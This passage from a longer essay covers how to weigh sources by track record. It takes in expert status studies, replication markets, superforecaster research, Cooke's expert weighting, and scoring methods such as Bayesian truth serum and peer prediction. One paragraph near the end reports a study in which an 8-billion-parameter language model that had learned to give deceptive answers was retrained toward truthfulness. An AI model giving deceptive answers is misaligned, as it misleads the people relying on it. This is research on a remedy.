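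A typical academic was off by 169 points, or roughly 9% of the average score. Undergraduates did somewhat worse, MBA students clearly worse, and online workers recruited as forecasters much worse. But when DellaVigna and Pope scored people only on whether they put the 15 groups in the right order, the academics' advantage disappeared. The other forecasters mostly had a sensible idea of which incentives would work better, and their main mistake was guessing too low for all of them. An assistant asked how much a bonus would increase output should therefore prefer the academics' forecasts. If the user only wants to know whether a bonus would work better than a donation, the academics' standing matters much less.

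### Eminent experts against ordinary ones

In the same experiment, the most distinguished academics were not the most accurate. Full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors. When DellaVigna and Pope divided the academics into three groups by citation count, the least-cited group did best. Having written a paper on the kind of incentive in question didn't help either, and the data ruled out an improvement of more than 9 points, or about 5% of the typical error.

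When DellaVigna and Pope asked the academics which groups would forecast best, they wrongly expected highly cited researchers to do better and PhD students to do worse. An assistant that asked economists whom to trust would have received wrong advice, at least about this task.

The task was unusual, and most forecasters finished it in about 20 minutes. DellaVigna and Pope suggest that experts might have a larger advantage on questions that depend on institutional detail, such as health insurance, or when they have time to run a pilot study.

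In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested scientists on facts from their own fields. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in areas such as public health, animal disease and weed ecology. The scientists introduced themselves briefly, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they and everyone else would do. The researchers used each person's average rating from the others as a measure of status.

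Next, the participants estimated quantities that the organisers knew and they did not, such as unpublished experimental results. They then saw one another's estimates, discussed them in most cases, and answered again. The questions tested factual knowledge rather than forecasting, so they should have been easier for people with more training.

In every workshop, people with more years in the field got significantly higher status ratings, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. People also agreed on the rankings, even when they had just met and had heard each person speak for about a minute.

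The ratings did not reliably predict who would be right. The table shows the correlation between status and error in each workshop. A negative number means that people with higher status made smaller errors.

| Workshop | Experts | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
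| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them. But nine of the twelve are negative, the direction that favours high-status experts, and the workshops were too small to detect a modest link. In a group of 20, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant. If the true figure were −0.2, the result from a group that size would fall short of significance almost nine times out of ten. Scores based on five to ten questions are also noisy, which tends to weaken any correlation.

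The average correlation across the six workshops, with more weight on the larger ones, is about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.01 in both cases, so the data fit a modest advantage for high-status experts somewhat better than no advantage. But at a correlation of −0.19, if an assistant picked two of these scientists at random, the higher-status one would be more accurate about 56% of the time.

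Consulting several experts helped more than finding the most respected one. In the workshops, average accuracy improved after every discussion, and the group's average answer was usually at least as good as its highest-status member's. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average of all the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Averaging the forecasts of just five academics would have reduced the typical error from 169 points to 114.

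### Journals and citations

An assistant is more likely to see a paper than to meet its author, and may judge the paper by its journal's name. Many universities use the journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent articles get. Dougherty and Horne studied what this measures in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (2022). They collected 190 attempts to repeat published studies, most of them in psychology, and 80 of the attempts succeeded.

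Studies from journals with higher impact factors replicated less often, if anything, but the evidence was too weak to rely on. A study's citation count didn't predict whether it would replicate. In a subset of 100 studies, the prestige of the first author's institution and the number of citations to that author's work didn't predict it either. Surprising findings tended to replicate less often, so an assistant might learn more from how surprising a claim is than from where it appeared.

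Dougherty and Horne found one advantage for higher-impact journals in a much larger set of about 45,000 articles. They used software to find reporting errors that changed whether a result was statistically significant. The journals with the lowest impact factors had about four such errors per hundred tests, while those with the highest had just under two. Nearly all of the improvement came below an impact factor of 2, which is quite low. A journal's standing might therefore help an assistant avoid the most careless journals, but not choose among the rest.

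Even so, publication in a respected journal doesn't show that a paper is probably right. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the latest large test, part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in 54 well-known journals, covering subjects from economics to education, and succeeded for 49% of the papers. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

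A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the circumstances may have differed in an important way. The researchers also had to choose studies they could afford to repeat. But an assistant that treats a single social-science paper's finding as settled because it recognises the journal will often be wrong.

The SCORE teams also looked for other signs of whether a finding would hold up. According to *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, predictions by people and by machines had a median correlation of 0.23 with how well findings replicated. Other possible indicators of credibility had a median correlation of 0.08 with whether a finding survived repetition or reanalysis, although a few did much better.

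More recently, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) tested a different kind of research. It used AI to reanalyse finance papers that rely on natural experiments, which are events such as a change in the law that affects some companies and not others. After allowing for the papers' other characteristics, it found that the journal a paper appeared in made no statistically significant difference to whether its claims held up.

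Papers with stronger published evidence did hold up better in reanalysis. If one paper's main result was about 2.7 times as large as another's relative to its margin of error, the share of reanalyses that supported it was 18 percentage points higher on average. An assistant can get that ratio from the paper without knowing anything about the journal, which supports judging evidence directly.

### Doctors and their patients

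Medicine is a useful check on these results because patients' survival matters more than a quiz score. Tsugawa, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018, *BMJ*) compared doctors by the ranking of their medical schools, using about a million emergency hospital admissions of older Americans. Patients were about equally likely to die within 30 days whether their doctor had gone to a top school or a low-ranked one. Graduates of the higher-ranked schools had slightly fewer patients readmitted.

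Doctors' knowledge at the end of their training did seem to matter. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024, *JAMA*) compared newly trained American hospital doctors by their scores on the national certification exam in internal medicine. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter were about 8% less likely to die within a week than those whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter. The ratings that supervisors had given the same doctors during training didn't predict patients' deaths.

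Both studies observed ordinary care, so differences between the patients or the hospitals could explain part of the results. But the results fit with Burgman's workshops, where colleagues' opinions were also a weak guide. They also give some support to credentials, because doctors need to pass that exam to become certified. Neither study compared doctors with people who had never been to medical school.

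### Why the two comparisons differ

Standing can be a good way to identify experts and still be a poor guide to which expert is best. Professions admit people partly on ability, so their members differ less in ability than the public does, which leaves less for standing to predict. Height, for example, matters a great deal in basketball, but it would be a poor way to choose between two professional players.

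The effect can be large. Suppose standing correlates at 0.5 with accuracy in the whole population, and both follow a bell curve. Among the 5% of people with the highest standing, the correlation would be only about 0.21. That is close to the size of the average correlation in Burgman's workshops, so weak results among experts don't show that expertise is worthless.

An assistant should therefore usually prefer a doctor's view of a drug to a random stranger's, and give little extra weight to the doctor's title or famous hospital. How to treat the hobbyist who forecasts Fed meetings is less clear. The laypeople in these studies were students, online workers and members of the public answering unfamiliar questions, and none of them had forty scored forecasts on the same subject. Their poor results are a reason to be sceptical of a hobbyist with no record, but they are little evidence about one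 who has beaten a bank's chief economist.

Their titles justify giving the professor's forecast at most slightly more weight than the lecturer's. If the assistant had no scores for either of them and no view of its own, it could start by averaging their forecasts, which would put the chance of a rate cut at 25%. That is still below the 29% at which waiting becomes worthwhile, so the borrower should fix the loan today.

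## Whether forecasting skill lasts, carries over and can be detected

The hobbyist's forty scored forecasts help the borrower only if people who have forecast well usually continue to. Luck also produces good records. If a thousand hobbyists tossed coins to predict whether the Fed would cut rates at each of its next eight meetings, about four of them would get all eight right. An assistant that ranked sources by past accuracy would put those four at the top. Finding out how much of a record is skill requires checking how the top forecasters do next time.

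### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test or a downgrade of Greek government debt. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, the volunteer team that Tetlock and Mellers helped to lead.

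After each season of about nine months, the project named the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental group superforecasters. It put the 60 from the first season into five teams of 12. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores would have moved back towards the average in the second season. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign of this regression to the mean. The table shows average Brier scores in the second season, converted from the project's doubled scale.

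| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In teams, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The project assigned ordinary forecasters to these groups at random, so the first four rows show the effects of training and teamwork. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Teamwork helped more, apparently because members shared news and challenged one another's reasons.

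No such comparison exists for the superforecasters, because nobody sent half of the top 2% back to ordinary teams. The last row therefore reflects both their skill and the benefit of working with eleven other excellent forecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate for two years in a row and lists this richer environment as one reason. A superforecaster who leaves the team may not stay as accurate.

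### How much of a record lasts

Ordinary forecasters give a cleaner measure, because most of them kept working under the same conditions. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared their rankings from one season to the next. Among people who stated probabilities, the correlation was 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. Among people who traded in the project's play-money markets, who were ranked by profit, it was only 0.25 and 0.18. One large bet can determine a trader's profit for the season, so profit is a weaker measure of skill than a Brier score.

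These correlations are probably too low because they exclude everyone who reached the top 2%. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) cites a higher correlation, 0.65, from Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, along with the finding that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year.

Forecasters' accuracy is more consistent within a single period than from one season to the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves and found a correlation of 0.74 between the scores on each half. They put the correlation across seasons at about 0.45. It may be lower because some forecasters lose interest, or because methods that suit one year's news don't suit the next year's.

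A correlation of 0.45 implies a good deal of regression to the mean. If scores in both seasons follow a bell curve, someone who beats 98% of the others in one season can expect to beat about 82% of them in the next. That person is still a good forecaster, but an assistant that expected them to finish in the top 2% again would give them too much weight.

The usual alternatives were much worse predictors. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, holding a postgraduate degree had a correlation of 0.01 with forecasting error, and people's ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of zero. Everyone in the project had at least a bachelor's degree, so this doesn't show that education is useless. Intelligence test scores did better, with a correlation of about -0.27, meaning that people with higher scores tended to make smaller errors.

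Choosing people by their records also improved the project's combined forecasts. In the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared crowds of superforecasters with ordinary crowds more than three times as large, and the superforecasters' Brier scores were about 21% better. Some of these superforecasters traded individually in a market and still beat the market of ordinary forecasters, so teamwork can't explain the whole advantage.

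Clever arithmetic helped less than choosing the right people. The project's most elaborate method gave the most accurate member of the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of a middling one. It then pushed the average p away from 50%, using the formula

p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5),

which turns 70% into 78%. The reason for this step is that each person usually knows only part of the relevant information, so their average tends to be too cautious. But a plain average of the forecasts from any two superforecaster teams that Atanasov and colleagues sampled, or about 26 people, beat this method applied to all the ordinary teams.

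The crowds of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters were about equally well calibrated in the team competition. The superforecasters won by separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't, like Brier's rain forecasters.

### Other subjects and longer horizons

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) sorted the tournament's questions by world region, format and how long they stayed open. People who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying skill explained much of the variation.

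Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found a weaker link across subjects. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, experts' calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it, while their short-range and long-range calibration correlated at 0.53. A good record on one subject is therefore some evidence of skill on neighbouring subjects, but it should count for less there.

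Nearly all of these questions concerned politics and economics, so the results are little evidence about whether the skill carries over to medicine.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. Slate Star Codex repeats the claim, and Atanasov and colleagues repeat it without the number. The columnist David Ignatius published the figure in the *Washington Post* in November 2013, citing a participant in the project.

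*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review of the evidence by the consultancy Arb Research, relied mainly on an unpublished study led by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA. Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project's methods with a prediction market for intelligence analysts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

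However, that method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. Goldstein's team also picked it after seeing the results, though several other methods did nearly as well. It was a weighted average of stated probabilities, while the analysts were trading in a market with apparently little activity. When Arb compared the volunteers' own market with the analysts' market, the two did about equally well. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

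Two executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, have since confirmed that nobody compared superforecasters directly with analysts in that study. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler add that a superforecasters' market a year later was about as accurate as the winning method. This makes it plausible that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market, but the two groups never forecast the same questions. No one knows how much of the 34.7% the analysts could have gained by combining their forecasts differently, either.

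Written reports, which are what analysts normally produce, are even harder to score. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked other experienced analysts to translate the wording into probabilities. The translators' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, according to Arb, so a report's apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read it.

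Arb concluded more broadly that top forecasters almost certainly beat the general public and very probably beat simple statistical models, but that few studies had tested them against experts. In the best of those studies, the forecasters performed about as well as health professionals. The only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, which was unpublished, found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. Arb also suspected that experts might do better in technical fields such as machine learning, but was only 40% confident of this.

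### Superforecasters and experts on the same questions

The later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

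By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts for them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

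Although the two groups tied overall, they differed on some subjects. Both underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters did so by much more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the exam-style test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
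| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was almost twice as large. An assistant that always preferred one group would have been less accurate on one of the two subjects.

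The typical superforecaster and the typical expert both failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. An assistant can apply both rules without consulting anyone. But taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other would have.

Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views about disasters by 2100, so it does little to help decide whose estimate of the long-term danger from AI or pandemics to believe.

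The Forecasting Research Institute has also set up panels of experts and skilled forecasters to predict AI progress and the biological risks from AI. We can learn which group is more accurate only as the questions resolve, and the persuasion tournament's next large batch is due to resolve in 2030. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* takes a similar position to Arb's, that generalists can outperform experts but more research is needed on how large their advantage is and in which subjects they have one.

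### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Most experts have never entered a forecasting tournament. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method called the classical model to give them a short track record on the spot, and described it in a 1991 book. Atanasov and Himmelstein mention it as an early example of scoring people on how well their confidence matches their knowledge.

In a typical study, experts answer ten or more test questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, such as the number of cases in an unpublished trial, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall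 outside the range from low to high about one time in ten.

Each expert gets two scores. The first is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by chance, show a mismatch at least as large as the expert's. The second rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be right by giving a wide enough range. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose first score falls below a cutoff. The organisers then apply the weights to the experts' answers to the questions they actually want answered.

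A few test questions can greatly change an expert's weight. Suppose two experts answer the same ten questions, and the true value falls outside the first expert's range on one question and outside the second's on five. If the other true values were spread fairly evenly around their middle estimates, the first expert's calibration score would be about 0.68 and the second's about 0.014. If their ranges were also equally narrow, the first expert would get almost 50 times the second's weight.

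Such weights should do well on the questions used to set them, so a fair test has to hold some questions back. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Robert Clemen (2008) left out one question at a time, set the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. The weighted combination beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies. If neither method were better, it would win at least that many about one time in five by chance.

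Cooke objected that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against weighting. If an expert did badly on a question, removing it raises that expert's weight, and the higher weight is then used on that same question. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) instead set the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies on the paper's combined measure.

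On the questions held back, Cooke's weights scored higher overall than equal weights because their ranges were much more informative, even though they were less well calibrated. That left room for disagreement about how to judge the two methods. An engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall might prefer the wider ranges from equal weights, while someone choosing between two plausible estimates might prefer the narrower ones.

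### How many questions it takes

Suppose one source is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and another on 60%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a risk of no more than 5% of declaring the first source better if they are in fact equally good. Statisticians call this 80% power at a one-sided 5% level. The cutoffs on the bell curve for these two requirements are 0.842 and 1.645, and the number of questions each source must answer is roughly

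(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 278.

A slightly more exact formula gives 280. At eight meetings a year, the Fed would take 35 years to provide that many. Larger differences are much easier to detect, and smaller ones much harder:

| Accuracy of the two sources | Questions needed for each |
|---|---|
| 70% and 65% | about 1,080 |
| 70% and 60% | about 280 |
| 80% and 60% | about 64 |
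| 90% and 60% | about 25 |

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Questions about eight Fed decisions in a year when inflation surges are not independent, because one wrong belief about inflation could make all eight forecasts wrong.

Comparing sources on the same questions can reduce the number needed to tell which is better, since some questions are hard for everybody. Suppose both sources are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 25%. Only the better one is right on 15%, and only the worse one is right on 5%. Their accuracies are still 70% and 60%, but about 120 shared questions are now enough. If their mistakes were unrelated, sharing questions would reduce the number very little, if at all.

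Graded probabilities can help even more. Suppose each event in a set has a 90% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 90% every time while another says 60%. Scored on yes or no, they get identical results however many questions they answer, because both always predict that the event will happen. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.09, and roughly 25 shared questions would be enough to detect that difference. Real forecasters seldom differ so consistently, so telling them apart would usually take more questions.

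Sorting people into good and bad groups is also easier than judging one person. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions, when people had answered about 15 of them on average. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the remaining 174 questions. A former participant in the project suggests in Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish an individual's reliable skill from lucky guesses.

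Other signs of skill can help while a forecaster's record is short. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that accurate forecasters tended to revise their probabilities often and in small steps, and that their first estimates tended to be close to the crowd's. In one study they describe, people answered 30 questions. When two of them were compared, the one who stayed closer to the crowd was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. Closeness to the crowd can be measured before any question resolves, but it would count against someone who was right when everyone else was wrong. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, but an assistant can't require a source, such as a bank's economist, to take it.

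Timing also affects forecasters' scores. The project's forecasters were much more accurate in a question's last week than in its first, so a mediocre forecaster can look good by waiting. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* adjusts for how long before the outcome people made their forecasts. If the hobbyist posts the day before each Fed meeting and the economist publishes a month ahead, their scores aren't comparable without a similar adjustment.

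If the hobbyist and the economist forecast at the same time, the hobbyist's average lead of 0.09 over forty meetings is fairly good evidence of greater skill. Suppose the difference between their scores at a single meeting has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the meetings are independent. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.3/√40, or about 0.047, so the lead is 1.9 standard errors. If the two were equally good, a lead that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But if the assistant found this hobbyist by searching through a hundred similar records, it should expect about three of them to look this good even if none were any better than the economist.

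## Claims that have no outcome to score

An assistant can compare the hobbyist with the bank's economist because the Fed announces a decision eight times a year. Most questions people ask are never settled by an announcement like that. The woman who asked about interest rates and acetaminophen might next ask how many bags her airline allows, why her tomatoes died and whether she should move closer to her parents. She could find sources that disagree on each question, and forecasting scores would be little help in choosing between them. This is the resolvability gap, and its size depends on the kinds of claims an assistant passes on.

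### What could score a claim

| Kind of claim | Example question | What could score an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event due soon | Will the Fed cut rates in March? | The Fed's statement on 17 March |
| Event decades away | Will the sea flood my street by 2060? | The outcome, long after the user has bought the house |
| Present fact | Can I take two bags on this flight? | The airline's current rules |
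| Cause or counterfactual | Would my tomatoes have lived if I had watered them less? | At best, experiments on other tomatoes |
| Interpretation or definition | Is *The Turn of the Screw* really about ghosts? | Nothing, unless somebody has the power to settle it |
| Value judgement | Should I move closer to my parents? | Nothing |

One question can involve several of these claims. Whether to take acetaminophen for a fever in pregnancy depends on what the studies found, which is a present fact. It also depends on whether the drug or the fever caused any difference they found, and on how much risk is worth accepting for some relief. That last judgment depends partly on how much the woman minds having a fever, which an assistant can't learn from any source's track record.

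Official status matters for some definitions because it gives a source the authority to set them. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, decides which foods can carry its organic label, so it can't be wrong about that in the way it can be wrong about next year's harvest. An assistant should follow the department on what the label means even if its harvest forecasts are poor.

Forecasting seems to be a small part of what people want from chatbots. Researchers from OpenAI and Harvard classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. Practical guidance, including tutoring, made up about 29% of use, and information seeking and writing made up 24% each, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. These were the three largest categories in the study, and none of them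 is forecasting.

The categories describe what users wanted, though, not whether anyone could score the answers. A request for information might concern last night's football result, next week's weather or the causes of the First World War. Mortgage advice may contain an unstated forecast of interest rates. The data also cover only consumer accounts and are more than a year old, so they give at best a rough idea of the gap.

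Advocates of track records should probably look beyond forecasts. Many questions are about present facts, and somebody could check a sample of a source's factual claims in an afternoon. A newspaper that keeps getting names, dates and quotations wrong has a track record even if it never predicts anything.

### Borrowing a record from nearby questions

When a claim can't be scored, an assistant can look at how often its source was right about similar claims that could be. Cooke's test questions rely on this inference. It is easiest to justify when the source uses the same methods for both kinds of claim. An epidemiologist who estimates a drug's effects from health records, for example, uses much the same methods whether or not anyone later runs a randomised trial. If trials have confirmed eight of ten earlier estimates, the eleventh deserves some trust even without a trial.

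A good record of forecasting elections is almost no evidence that the forecaster is right about why the Roman Republic fell. Forecasting elections requires polls, past results and practice at turning them into probabilities, while explaining the fall of the Republic requires knowledge of Latin, inscriptions and the theories other historians have already ruled out. Some good habits may carry over, such as a reluctance to be certain.

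Researchers can measure how much of a source's record in one subject carries over to another if they can score both. Tetlock could do this for experts inside and outside their specialties, but nobody can do it for elections and Roman history, because claims about Roman history have no outcomes to score. The assistant has to judge how similar the two subjects are, and it can't test that judgement.

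Sources may also take more care over claims they expect someone to check. One remedy is to pick the claims to check at random, after the source has made them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only some chance that anyone will apply it. If a fact-checker scores one claim in twenty, the expected penalty is a twentieth of what it would be if every claim were scored, but the source still minimizes it by stating its real belief. The random sample also gives a fair estimate of how accurate the unchecked claims are. This helps with claims that take a lot of work to check, but not with claims that can't be checked at all.

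### Betting on which studies will replicate

Scientific findings are an example of claims that are expensive to check. Before a team repeats a published experiment, other researchers can bet on whether it will find the effect again. This is a small version of Hanson's market in scientific claims, in which the result of the replication settles the bets.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four such projects, which covered 103 findings. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 73% of them. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) breaks this down:

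| What the price predicted | Number of findings | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72 | 47 (65%) |
| Failure | 31 | 28 (90%) |

Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 51% of the findings, so the traders clearly had some useful information. But they were too trusting, expecting 72 findings to hold up when only 50 did. An assistant should therefore treat a low price as a serious warning about a finding and a high price as fairly weak support for it.

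The researchers' average survey answers correlated with the outcomes at 0.56, compared with 0.58 for the market prices, so a market may not have been needed to show what they knew. This gives some support to deferring to a scientific community, because its members could often tell a solid finding from a flimsy one before anyone repeated the experiment.

A successful replication can confirm a result without confirming the explanation for it. If a second experiment finds that shoppers spend more when a shop plays slow music, it confirms the difference in spending but not the original paper's explanation that the music relaxed them. A user may be asking about the explanation. Researchers also can't replicate historical events, such as the fall of the Roman Republic.

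### Scoring answers against other answers

For claims that nothing will settle, economists and computer scientists have designed scores that depend only on what other people say. The simplest rewards people for agreeing. In a computer game from 2004, two players labelled the same picture and earned points if their labels matched. The problem is that this rewards common knowledge, so an expert does best by hiding any knowledge beyond that. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should still type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

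Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to score answers that can't be checked against an outcome. People give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave them.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates the idea with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to realise that most others don't.

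Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Everyone knows these figures and starts out thinking both possibilities are equally likely. Each person then has a private hunch towards yes or no. By Bayes' rule, someone who leans towards yes should put the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60%, and so expect 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes. Someone who leans towards no should put the chance at 20%, and expect 66% to say yes. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% of people say yes, but the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%.

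| Answer | Average predicted share | Actual share | Score: log(actual/predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 73% | 60% | −0.20 |
| No | 27% | 40% | 0.40 |

"No" loses the vote but gets the higher score, and it is correct.

Prelec and colleagues tried this on 490 questions about subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Choosing the answer that was more popular than predicted led to 21% fewer errors than choosing the majority's answer. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. The researchers could count the errors only because every question had a known answer, so the results don't show how well the method works on questions without one. They also warn that the method finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, which may be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

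Peer prediction, a related method, scores a source by how much its answer helps a judge predict another source's answer. It doesn't ask the sources to predict the group's answers. If seeing the first answer raises the judge's probability for the second from 50% to 68%, the first source scores log(0.68/0.5), or about 0.31.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They took a model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to give deceptive answers and trained it towards answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the judge was a model with only 135 million parameters. They also proved that if everybody starts with the same beliefs, nobody can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. This remains approximately true when starting beliefs differ, provided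 the group is large and varied enough.

In this proof, honesty means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. Suppose two websites are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They will agree 68% of the time, and if yes and no are equally likely overall, each website's average score is about 0.07. Suppose two other websites copy all their answers from the same news agency. They always agree, so each scores log 2, or about 0.69. They would score the same if the agency tossed a coin for its answers. An assistant that ranked websites by this score would put the copiers above the independent ones.

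Another problem is that peer prediction and the truth serum are meant to motivate people who know how they will be scored. Someone who wrote a web page ten years ago can't respond to a reward that an assistant introduces today, so a high score may show only that the page resembles other pages.

### Predicting good forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) try to make agreement a better substitute for truth by choosing whom people have to agree with. They split accurate forecasters into two teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth will do best by working hard too.

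The method depends on that expectation. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero without doing any work. They would win the same prize in each case, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. Karger and colleagues suggest including people known for conscientious work, so that the others have to match them.

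They tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast things like Covid cases and oil prices less than a month ahead. On the main measure, people rewarded for predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say were about as accurate as people rewarded for their Brier scores, and both groups beat people with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which also covered the forecasters' ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring. Lehmann notes that the participants weren't predicting one another, as they would under the proposed method. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, in which case trying to predict the truth was the obvious strategy.

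In a second study, Karger and colleagues used the method on causal claims. In the summer of 2020, they asked two teams how many American lives various Covid policies would save. Ordinary conditional forecasts can mislead about a policy's effect because governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are rising. A forecaster who believes masks work might still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one. The researchers avoided this problem by asking what would happen if the government imposed each policy immediately.

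The teams never communicated, but they ranked the 13 policies and combinations of policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which could be checked later. The two teams' combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the official count was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. So two teams of excellent forecasters can agree closely on which policies are best while seriously underestimating the epidemic's death toll.

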